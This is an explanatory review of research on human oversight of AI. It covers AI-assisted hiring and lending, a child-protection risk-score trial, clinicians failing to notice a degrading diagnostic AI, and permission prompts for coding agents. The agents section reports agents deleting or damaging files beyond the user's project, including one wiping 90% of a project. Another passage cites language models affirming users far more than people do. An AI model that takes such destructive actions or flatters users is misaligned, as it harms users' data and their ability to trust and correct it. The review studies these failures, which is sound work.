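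In Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Megalokonomou argues that telling people AI can be wrong isn't enough, and that training should show them when their own judgement is likely to fail. The warning in the hiring and lending experiment was ineffective, which supports her first point. Her team is still developing the training.

### Green's case against oversight policies

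If professionals can't reliably correct a system even when it comes with a warning, or a mark even when they have the answers, perhaps the mistake is asking them to. The policy scholar Ben Green argued this in a 2022 article on government algorithms, which NIST included in its reading list. Policies that require human oversight assume that people can recognise bad recommendations and will override them for good reasons. Green argued that the research shows otherwise, because people accept wrong advice, reject right advice and bring their own prejudices to the choice.

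He also claims that policies requiring human review can do harm even when the reviewer has no effect. An agency that wants to use a faulty or controversial tool can point to the person who checks it, and critics may then accept a system they would have opposed. The vendor and the agency can also blame the reviewer. The policy gives a false sense of security and leaves the tool's faults in place.

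Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm for a decision, and give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting the algorithm. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This is more demanding than NIST's MAP 3.5, which leaves the assessment to the organisation.

In two experiments, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*) asked 7,651 people to judge the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. People considered decisions by an algorithm less fair than decisions by a human. This gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the review was minimal. It closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers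 warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight can make a flawed process look legitimate.

The study shows that the public can't be expected to notice when human review is ineffective. It doesn't show that courts or agencies adopt worse tools because a human review step makes them acceptable, since it measured the opinions of observers rather than defendants.

### Replies to Green

One objection to Green's proposal is that decisions made without AI have faults too. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals who chose without AI favoured some groups and did no better than chance. If an agency had to prove that a new tool was fair but never had to examine its existing practice, it could keep that practice even if it was less fair than the tool. The proposal could address this by requiring agencies to compare the tool and its reviewers with the current process. Cost is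 a harder problem, since a small town can't run an experiment with 1,411 professionals and would probably have to rely on tests that vendors paid for.

Another reply is that people's failures in experiments don't prove that oversight always fails. Reviewers may do better when they know something the system doesn't, as they appear to have done in a field trial in child protection. Similarly, most of the teachers who told Goulas and colleagues they had reservations about AI marking worried that it would miss a student's circumstances, such as illness or a difficult home. Neither experiment gave reviewers this kind of information, so both may understate what people can contribute. This reply limits Green's argument without refuting it, because he asked for evidence that a form of oversight works and would presumably accept a good trial.

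Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, accepts that oversight often fails but disputes the usual explanation, because researchers and regulators tend to treat oversight as a matter between one person and one machine. She argues that professionals develop their expertise through dealings with other people, so their ability to oversee AI also depends on their relationships with colleagues, the system's developers and the people their decisions affect.

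AI can weaken these relationships. A precise-looking score may make a recruiter feel no need to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that affirmed them. A reviewer who gets used to agreement may become less willing to hear criticism. Banks wants developers to study how professionals work, and professionals to help choose data and monitor the models.

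The Joint Research Centre's interviews suggest that managers belong on her list. The volunteers didn't want to challenge their organisation's guidelines, and closer contact with colleagues wouldn't help much if everyone deferred to the same manager. Affected people, such as rejected applicants, are in a better position to object because they don't have to please the organisation.

Banks's article is an opinion piece, and she doesn't test whether better relationships lead to fewer errors. Better relationships could also spread bias. German professionals in the experiment preferred German applicants, so a German recruiter who asked a German colleague for a second opinion might have heard the same preference again.

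## A field trial of a risk score in child protection

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) gave child protection teams in a large Colorado county a risk score for randomly chosen families, then used hospital records to find out what happened to the children. Few studies of people working with an algorithm in a real job measure its effect on harm. The teams were better placed to use an algorithm than the recruiters and lenders in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, who decided alone and had no information about the applicants beyond what the system had. The teams discussed each case together and had information that the model lacked.

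### The decision and the score

US child protection agencies receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year and can't visit every family. In the trial county, three or four teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to review new reports. A team hears the report read aloud, looks up the family's history and takes notes in a shared document. It then discusses the case until everyone agrees whether to send an investigator, and it sends one about 30% of the time. If a team misses a child in danger, the abuse may continue, but an unnecessary investigation can be intrusive and traumatic for a family.

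The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether the agency will place a child in foster care within two years. The chance is below 0.5% for a child who scores 1, about 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The Centre for Social Data Analytics, a research group, trained the model on about 500,000 records from 2010 to 2014. If the model compared a child who later went into foster care with one who didn't, it would rank the first child as higher risk about 76% of the time.

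Most of the model's predictive power comes from the family's past contact with child protection. The model doesn't use the new report, because the text of reports never reaches the state servers that produce the scores. The teams could already look up nearly all the history the model used, so the score only summarised it. They got no explanation of individual scores but knew what kinds of information went into them.

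Before the trial, the teams practised on examples in which the score was a poor guide. State law requires an investigation when a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and the child's score is low. A child with a long history may score high, but the team shouldn't investigate if the new allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

### How the trial worked

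The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. The 4,681 observations are children, who appeared on 2,832 reports because one report can name several siblings. Grimon and Mills randomised by household. The team's screen showed a score for each child in half the households and no scores for the rest. A household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again.

Managers encouraged the teams to look at the score, but nobody had to use or follow it. The notes record a score for 73% of the children who had one available. Teams probably looked at the score for a larger share, since some may have done so without writing it down.

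To measure harm, the researchers counted hospital visits of six kinds that doctors and researchers associate with maltreatment, including injuries, exposure to drugs or alcohol, and emergency visits that proper care might have prevented. They started counting 30 days after the report and combined the six into a harm index. The index is an indirect measure, because many injured children have not been maltreated. But it doesn't depend on the agency's own judgement, and hospitals recorded children's visits whether or not anyone had investigated their families.

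### Fewer injuries from the same number of investigations

In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the score had no effect.

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (21% fewer) | 0.068 |
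| Emergency, urgent or trauma admissions per child | 0.543 | −0.069 (13% fewer) | 0.112 |
| Children in the worst 1% for harm | 1.5% | −0.9 points (60% fewer) | 0.004 |

The evidence favours a real reduction in harm, but its size is much less certain. The standard error of the 21% fall in injury admissions implies a 95% confidence interval from about 43% fewer admissions to 2% more. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of these falls was significant at the 5% level, and the fall in the combined index was only just significant. Grimon and Mills had registered the six measures before the trial, but not the method of combining them or the analysis of the worst 1%. A simple count of separate hospital visits fell by 13%, with a p-value of 0.10. In an earlier version of *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) put the fall in child injuries at 29%.

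Teams with the score did not order more investigations, so any benefit must have come from choosing different families. Two results suggest that they did. Among children whose families the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was slightly lower when the team had the score, which suggests that those teams left fewer children in danger. When teams did order an investigation, investigators found earlier injuries in about 11% of cases with the score and 6% without. The investigators didn't normally see the score, so it probably didn't influence what they found.

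The tool cost about $280,000 over two years. Each maltreated child costs the public an estimated $62,500 at least, so the tool would pay for itself by preventing five cases.

### Black children and unequal harm

Without access to the score, teams were nearly twice as likely to investigate Black children as other children with similar scores. The gap was largest among children with below-average risk, where Black children were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than others. With the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children.

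This is a large change, but the sample had only 170 Black children, and some of the groups used in the comparison had as few as 23. In a group that small, one child changes the rate by more than four percentage points. Grimon and Mills found no sign that the change left more Black children in danger, but they had too few cases to rule it out.

Girls, Hispanic children and children from low-income families also suffered more harm than others when the teams had no score. With the score, the estimated gaps, including the one for Black children, were 50–80% smaller, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant combined result, which the researchers withdrew after finding an error in how they had used a statistics program. They now argue only that the score probably did not widen the gaps by ethnicity, gender or income,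 which the data support better than the claim that it narrowed them.

### What the teams did with the score

The teams investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at similar rates, with or without the tool, though the obvious way to use a risk score is to investigate the families with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills think the teams were also judging which children would benefit from a visit. Among children with the highest score, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year, so another might have added little.

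Suppose two children both score 19 because of old reports. The first already has a caseworker, and a neighbour has repeated a familiar complaint. The second child's father has just moved back in, and a teacher has noticed a bruise. The teacher's report gives the team a reason to visit the second child, even though the scores are the same.

The proposed explanation is that the score gave the teams a quick summary of the past, which left them more time to discuss what had changed. Their notes fit this explanation. Teams with the score were more likely to mention siblings or custody and to use words about time, such as "new" or "prior", each by about four percentage points. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases. Children did better with the score when the team's notes contained a sign of uncertainty, such as a question mark, but otherwise the score made no measurable difference.

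Word counts are weak evidence about what a team was thinking, and the researchers can't rule out that any number on the screen would have prompted more discussion of family history. The trial could have tested this by giving a third group of teams a short written summary of the history and no score.

Recordings from another Colorado county make the explanation less certain. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of team meetings in Douglas County, which used a similar tool. The meetings covered 207 reports, and the teams had a score for some of them. Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores but mostly ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said the model relied too heavily on history and lacked context. Eiermann and colleagues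 found only two cases in which staff changed a decision because of a high score.

Staff were right that the model lacked context, but they could use the same argument to dismiss any score they disliked. If teams in the main trial were as reluctant to change their minds as these staff were, it is hard to see how the score could have prevented a fifth of injury admissions. The score may have influenced discussions before teams reached a decision, or the true effect may be smaller than 21%.

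### Would the score have done better alone?

The trial compared teams that had a score with teams that didn't, so it shows what an algorithm can add to human judgement, whereas rules on human oversight, such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, depend on what people add to an algorithm. To measure that directly, the researchers would have needed a third group of families for whom decisions were based on the score alone. State law made this impossible, because some low-scoring reports require an investigation and some high-scoring ones don't qualify for one.

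Grimon and Mills estimated the missing result instead. They took the children whose teams had not seen a score, ranked them by the score the model had calculated, and estimated how much harm each child would have suffered if teams had investigated the top 30%.

| What the team decided | What the score alone would have decided | Estimate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | Actual hospital records |
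| Don't investigate | Don't investigate | Actual hospital records |
| Investigate | Don't investigate | Actual records, assuming the child would have been no worse off without a visit |
| Don't investigate | Investigate | Actual records, minus an assumed benefit from a visit |

Grimon and Mills tried a range of values for the benefit in the last row. Under the values they considered realistic, children did better when teams had the score than when the score decided alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. They write in their abstract that the combination of teams and the score "would outperform" automation, which, for harm to children, is a stronger claim than the result supports.

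The assumption in the third row favours the algorithm, provided that investigations don't themselves damage children's health, so the comparison is a fairly tough test of the teams. But the calculation also assumes that a visit helps every child equally, and the algorithm is a weak competitor because its score doesn't use what the caller has just reported. A model that used the report might do better than the teams, but we can't tell from this trial.

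The fairness estimate requires fewer assumptions, because it depends only on whom each method would investigate. The score alone would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did without it. Teams with the score avoided most of this increase, whereas the decisions of professionals in the hiring and lending experiment still reflected some of their system's bias.

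The researchers also asked whether the agency should require an investigation for every child with a very high score. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. Such a rule might therefore have helped teams without the tool, but would have added little for teams using it.

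### Trials and errors in two other counties

The main trial had no scores that were known to be wrong, so it couldn't test whether staff would notice a faulty one. Evidence on that question comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault caused a similar tool to show some incorrect scores for a time to staff who handle calls about suspected maltreatment. Researchers found that the staff's decisions generally moved closer to the model's assessments after the tool was introduced, but that staff were less likely to follow a score when the fault had made it wrong.

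This is better evidence that people notice errors than most laboratory studies provide, because the staff were doing their normal jobs and nobody had planted the mistakes. Staff were less likely to follow wrong scores, but they may not have caught all of them. The finding is about decisions, so it doesn't show whether any child was safer. Without a randomised comparison, other changes in the agency could also have affected how closely staff followed the tool.

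The Allegheny researchers found that the tool left racial and economic disparities about the same, although following the score alone would have produced much larger ones. Grimon and Mills cite two other evaluations of the county's tool that found racial disparities had narrowed.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a randomised trial of a risk score in Northampton County, covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and made few changes for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

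In the Colorado trial, by contrast, later reports did not fall significantly, and teams did not concentrate on high scorers. Staff in the two trials were making different kinds of decision, since the Northampton supervisors were choosing which cases needed closer scrutiny. Later reports are also a less reliable measure than hospital visits, because they depend on who happens to see the child. Even so, a second trial with a favourable result makes it less likely that the first trial's result was due to chance.

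### When people and AI do better together

These results look unusual beside the meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone mentioned earlier, which found that human-AI combinations performed worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. The trial doesn't contradict that finding, because it didn't measure how the score performed alone.

According to Grimon and Mills, the meta-analysis suggests that combinations of people and algorithms do best when the people know more about the task than the algorithm does and know where their advantage lies. The Colorado county's tool met both conditions. The county and its partners deliberately limited the model's information, and staff knew that only they had read the new report. If the score looked wrong, they could ask whether the report explained the difference.

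Grimon and Mills conclude that giving a model more data isn't always better when people make the final decision. This is plausible, but the trial didn't compare a narrow model with a broad one. A broad model would probably be more accurate, and its users might gain more from the accuracy than they would lose by having less to contribute. The group discussion may also have helped. Larger teams reduced some disparities more, but the researchers did not assign team sizes at random.

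Judges also have information that a risk score lacks, but the results in court have been less encouraging. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on the scores US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend or miss a hearing. They conclude that these scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. There is little evidence on when overriding a score improves a decision and when it makes it worse.

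A judge may notice real remorse that no database records, but may also be swayed by a defendant's manner or by tiredness, and it is difficult to tell these apart afterwards. If a judge detains someone whom the score rated low risk, nobody can find out whether that person would have reoffended if released. The Colorado trial partly avoided this problem because hospitals treated children from both groups of families.

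The trial also shows why a high override rate is not necessarily bad. The children appear to have been safer even though the teams' decisions barely correlated with the score.

### Deciding which cases people should see

An organisation can also let the AI decide some cases alone and send the rest to people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) proposes a method for choosing which cases the AI should decide when the question has a yes or no answer. Let *x* be the AI's probability that the answer is yes. If its probabilities are accurate, following the AI gives the right answer with probability *max(x, 1 − x)*. Let *V(x)* be the share of cases that people get right when they see *x* and then decide. Under this method, the AI decides when *max(x, 1 − x)* is greater than *V(x)*, and a person decides otherwise.

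To estimate *V(x)*, they paid 1,501 online participants to judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true, with a bonus for each correct answer. The participants could search the web and saw a probability from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The table shows three points on the resulting curve.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Right if they follow the AI | Right when people decide |
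|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People helped when the AI's prediction was uncertain but made things worse when it was confident, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. The best policy was for people to decide only when the AI's probability was between 33% and 69%.

Agarwal and colleagues then tested this policy on new participants. It got 74.9% of statements right, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 72.3% when people decided every case with the AI's help. Hiding the AI's probability from people on the cases they received lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Nearly all the gain therefore came from dividing the cases well between people and the AI, rather than from having them work on the same case.

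In August 2026 they repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, with web access. The best policy would still send people 13.9% of the statements, but would beat the AI alone by less than half a percentage point. If people made every final decision with the model's help, accuracy would fall from 86.4% to 83.0%. This matches the earlier calculation about review, in which a reviewer who improves a weak system's results makes a strong system's results worse. The calculation assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's.

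The method would be hard to apply in child protection. The fact-checking statements had known answers, but an agency often never learns whether a child it didn't visit was in danger. The participants were members of the public, whereas social workers have training and information that the model lacks, so their *V(x)* could be very different. The law in the trial county also wouldn't allow decisions to be automated using a score.

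A hospital could use the method more easily for its brain-scan tool, because later scans and symptoms often show whether a patient had a bleed. It would have to measure its own radiologists' accuracy at each level of the tool's confidence. It would also have to keep checking the tool, because a 95% probability is a good reason to leave a case to the AI only while the AI is right in 95% of such cases.

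## Physicians checking an AI whose accuracy falls

A hospital's AI tool can become less accurate after passing its first tests. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). But reviewers often miss errors, so even a clinician who sees every output may not notice a decline, and it is uncertain whether a better interface would help.

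### The heart-sound experiment

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, reports an experiment in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI system. The researchers lowered the system's accuracy from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. In the last block they also mismatched the audio and visual cues. Neely (2026) summarises the experiment in the essay *A human in the loop is not a control*.

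The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. They would have done better to accept every answer from the AI at the start and reject every one at the end. Only six physicians (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse, and 18 (37.5%) said so when asked directly.

In the last block the AI was always wrong, so a physician could be right only by disagreeing with it. The physicians therefore rejected its answer in at least 58% of cases on average, yet most didn't report a decline in its accuracy. They may have treated each disagreement as a separate difficult case, or doubted what they heard. As with the biased hiring ranking, correcting individual answers doesn't fix the system.

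Neely reports that the researchers favour organisation-level controls, which can monitor thousands of decisions at once. The illustrative reviewer in the earlier table, who catches 40% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct outputs, would override 5.8% of outputs when the AI is right 90% of the time and 17.2% when it is right 60% of the time. Over 20 cases, overrides would rise from about one to three or four, which one doctor could attribute to chance. Over 1,000 cases, they would rise from 58 to 172. A hospital that tracked total overrides could detect the fall in accuracy even if none of its doctors had noticed it, unless they were accepting nearly every output.

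The experiment was a laboratory test of one diagnostic skill, and the researchers call it initial evidence. The system failed far more abruptly than most real ones do, although a slow decline would probably be harder to notice. Accuracy fell in a fixed order, so tiredness may have contributed to the later results. The mismatched cues also make it hard to say how much of the final drop came from the AI.

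Another limit is that 38% of the participants were still in training, and experience seems to offer some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

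### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

Some of the physicians in the heart-sound experiment gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think at the moment of decision when they might otherwise rely on a quick rule of thumb. Doctors used such methods before AI, including checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. The version that asks for a judgement first has four steps:

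1. The physician examines the case while the AI's answer stays hidden.
2. She records her own answer.
3. The AI's answer appears.
4. She compares the two, looks at the case again if they differ, and keeps or changes her answer.

People who see a suggestion first tend to stay near it, as the Greek teachers did with the marks they were shown. A physician who commits to a judgement before seeing the AI's has to change her own to agree with it, so she is less likely to overlook a disagreement.

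Early evidence was encouraging. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had one of three forcing designs, which made them answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

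| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled people's success when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse than people with no AI. Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy over all the questions. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people were correct about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. If forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by five when the AI is right, it lowers overall accuracy when the AI is wrong less than about a fifth of the time. This is a rough estimate, but many medical tools are wrong less often than that.

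The participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. When the AI was wrong, only people who enjoy effortful thinking did significantly better with forcing on the complete task, which included choosing a good replacement.

Later tests have had mixed results. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in a study of 373 participants making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment with theirs on diagnostic cases based on real patients. Physicians who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion and 82% after, while those who saw it first scored 85%. The three-point difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On final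 diagnoses and next steps, however, the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

The AI in that trial scored 87–90% alone, so physicians who kept their first opinion often risked passing up a better answer. The answer-first workflow also had a fault. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't keep its analysis separate from that answer. An AI that uses the physician's answer may repeat the physician's mistakes. Software can avoid this by generating the AI's answer before giving the AI the physician's.

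In the heart-sound experiment, answering first didn't improve performance overall. In the last block, physicians who answered first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. There are several possible reasons why this differs from the result with the meals:

- **Difficulty.** When the simulated AI overlooked the rice on a plate, anyone could see the rice. Classifying a heart sound takes training, and people easily give up an answer they weren't sure of.
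- **Misleading evidence.** With mismatched cues, physicians who answered first may have committed themselves to a judgement that the cues had already distorted.
- **False agreement.** An AI that is always wrong contradicts every correct first answer. If there are only two possible answers, it also confirms every mistaken one.
- **Chance.** A 13-point gap is less impressive when only 48 physicians took part.

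The experiment can't separate these explanations. Recording a first judgement is still useful for accountability, but a hospital shouldn't assume that it makes a doctor more accurate.

### Explanations and confidence displays

An explanation should let a reviewer follow the AI's reasoning and find the faulty step. But *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working it out independently.

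Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested three formats of GPT-4 output on 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan, either without AI or with one of the three formats.

| GPT-4's output | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis |
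|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% for the first |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. Their figures only partly support this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the diagnosis alone. Some of the format's benefit probably came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. The benefit remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the AI was right, but the format had no significant effect when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

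Radiologists with the ranked list followed a wrong first suggestion more than twice as often as the others. A doctor might expect the opposite, since considering alternatives is standard medical practice and should discourage fixation on one diagnosis. These rates come from few cases, because GPT-4's step-by-step answer was wrong for only four of the 20 patients and the first item on its list was wrong for seven.

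Explanations for images often take the form of a heatmap, which highlights the areas that influenced the AI. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiography, measured accuracy before and after people saw a heatmap and the AI's decision. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 among students) when it was wrong. If people had been able to spot a bad heatmap, their accuracy would have fallen little or not at all when the AI was wrong.

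A confidence display is meant to direct a reviewer's attention to the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. In their experiment with the meals, Buçinca and colleagues showed some people a message when the AI was unsure, giving its confidence as a percentage. These people did no better than those who saw only the explanation. Seeing the AI's probability also made almost no difference to accuracy in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. Neither experiment involved clinicians, who may be more used to working with probabilities.

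An AI's confidence display can become dangerous if the AI's accuracy falls. Suppose a tool marks 100 scans as 90% certain, but its accuracy on such scans has dropped to 60%. A radiologist who trusts the display expects 10 errors when there are 40, and so has reason to check those scans less carefully.

### Where AI and clinicians do better together

Colonoscopy is a more encouraging case. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious spots on the live image. Randomised trials have consistently shown that doctors find more adenomas and miss fewer with this help, according to the review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*.

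Checking is easy here because the mark shows the doctor where to look, and she can examine the spot at once. The software also adds to her search without replacing it. In a hypothetical case where she misses 20 of every 100 adenomas and the software marks half of those, she will miss only ten if she keeps searching as carefully as before.

Most of the extra growths found with AI are very small, and researchers don't yet know whether finding them prevents deaths. The examination takes only about nine seconds longer, but doctors also remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless. Removing them adds laboratory costs and worries patients without preventing cancer. More recent studies of everyday practice have also cast doubt on the gain in detection, according to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*.

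The benefit may depend on who is using the software. At one hospital, trainees found adenomas in 51.5% of 33 colonoscopies with AI and 27.2% of 81 without it, according to *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*. Experienced doctors with low detection rates didn't improve significantly. The study was retrospective, so the trainees' two groups of patients may have differed in other ways.

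AI has saved time in heart medicine. *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* (Buzby, 2026) describes a trial in which cardiologists reviewed draft reports on heart ultrasounds. Reports drafted by AI were no worse than those drafted by people, within a margin the researchers considered acceptable, and the cardiologists couldn't tell which were which. That is reassuring while the AI works well, but if its drafts became less accurate and remained as fluent, the writing would give cardiologists few clues to the decline.

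An AI tool can't help if clinicians don't use it. In a small comparison of AI-enabled and ordinary stethoscopes, the AI system detected 92.3% of patients with significant heart valve disease, while the usual examination detected 46.2%, according to HealthDay's *AI-enabled stethoscope detects more valvular heart disease cases* (2026). The AI system also raised more false alarms, and some of the researchers had ties to its maker. In a large British trial, however, giving AI stethoscopes to general practices didn't significantly increase heart failure diagnoses. Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, attributes this mainly to doctors not using them consistently.

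Doctors who used the AI stethoscope as intended diagnosed more heart failure. This is weaker evidence than the overall result, because they may have chosen to use it when they already suspected a heart problem.

### Clinicians' skill without the AI

Bainbridge warned that people who only monitor automation lose the skills they need when it fails. Natali (2025) describes a similar shift in medicine, as physicians move from diagnosing patients themselves to validating an AI's recommendations.

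A 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology found a possible example. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it. Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, a fall of about a fifth.

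Random assignment prevented doctors from reserving the easy patients for examinations without AI. But the comparison between the earlier and later periods wasn't randomised, and all four centres had adopted AI, so a change in patients, staff or workload could also explain the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urges caution about blaming AI alone.

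The decline was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates, which surprised the researchers. Chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre with an unusually high rate in one period tends to fall back in the next. The doctors may also have kept their skill but got used to waiting for the software to mark something. If so, a reminder to search actively might restore their performance faster than retraining.

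Using AI may affect beginners differently from experts. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI later scored better on colonoscopy quality measures than those who learned conventionally. The software may teach beginners what to look for, while experts who leave the searching to it get less practice. The study included only six endoscopists, though, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

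A stronger study would randomly assign doctors, instead of patients, to several months with or without AI, then test all of them without it. The drop in detection was visible because the Polish centres did some examinations without AI. A hospital that kept doing a few of these each month could track both its doctors' skill and how much the software was adding.

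## Permission prompts and activity logs for AI agents

Someone who supervises an AI agent has to judge a stream of actions, many of which take effect immediately, whereas a physician who checks an AI's diagnosis judges one answer at a time. An agent is software built around a language model that can use tools to pursue a goal, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, do this directly on a programmer's computer. Two of the main controls on them, permission prompts and logs, depend on people. Permission prompts ask the user before the agent acts, and logs record what it did.

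### How a coding agent asks permission

The user types a request, such as "fix this bug". The model proposes a step, and a surrounding program called a harness carries it out, since the model can't act on the computer directly. The harness returns the result, which the model uses to propose the next step. A session can run to hundreds of steps, and before each one the harness can check its rules and pause to ask the user for permission.

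*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user asking Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex asked for permission to run a short script that would check that the file existed, replace the word and search for the result. The user could approve the script and choose not to be asked again about that type of replacement command. The prompt showed the command but not the change it would make to the file.

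Users can generally approve an action once, approve all similar actions for the session or longer, or let the agent proceed without asking, which programmers call "YOLO mode". In some products, a second AI model can also make part of the decision. Approving all similar actions may cover more than users realize. For example, a user who stops the prompts for a find-and-replace command has approved its use on files the agent hasn't yet chosen, unless another safeguard blocks it.

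Products also differ in what they ask about by default. Zhong and colleagues compared the rules for the harnesses' own file tools.

| Product | Changing a file in the project | Files outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Refuses |
| Codex | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses changes |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks |
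| Cursor | Allows | Allows |

These rules don't cover commands the agent runs on the command line, and those commands can read or delete the same files. Harnesses try to cover these commands too by screening their text, but many different commands have the same effect, and a harmless-looking one can start a script that does almost anything.

### Reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. Among the cases of harm or attack, 42% reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Of the cases where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered, 40% involved some permanent loss.

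Problems with user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports (36%). In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request. A few reports involved both problems. Most of these failures therefore happened early in the chain from control to outcome, because users weren't using a control they had.

Some users turned off protection for practical reasons. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

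The reports can't show how often permission prompts fail, because people post about an agent that wiped a drive but rarely about a bad request they refused. They can't show that better prompts would have prevented the 105 cases either, because the causes overlap. The researchers also found fault with the model's behaviour in 168 reports and with the harness in 218.

### How people decide what to approve

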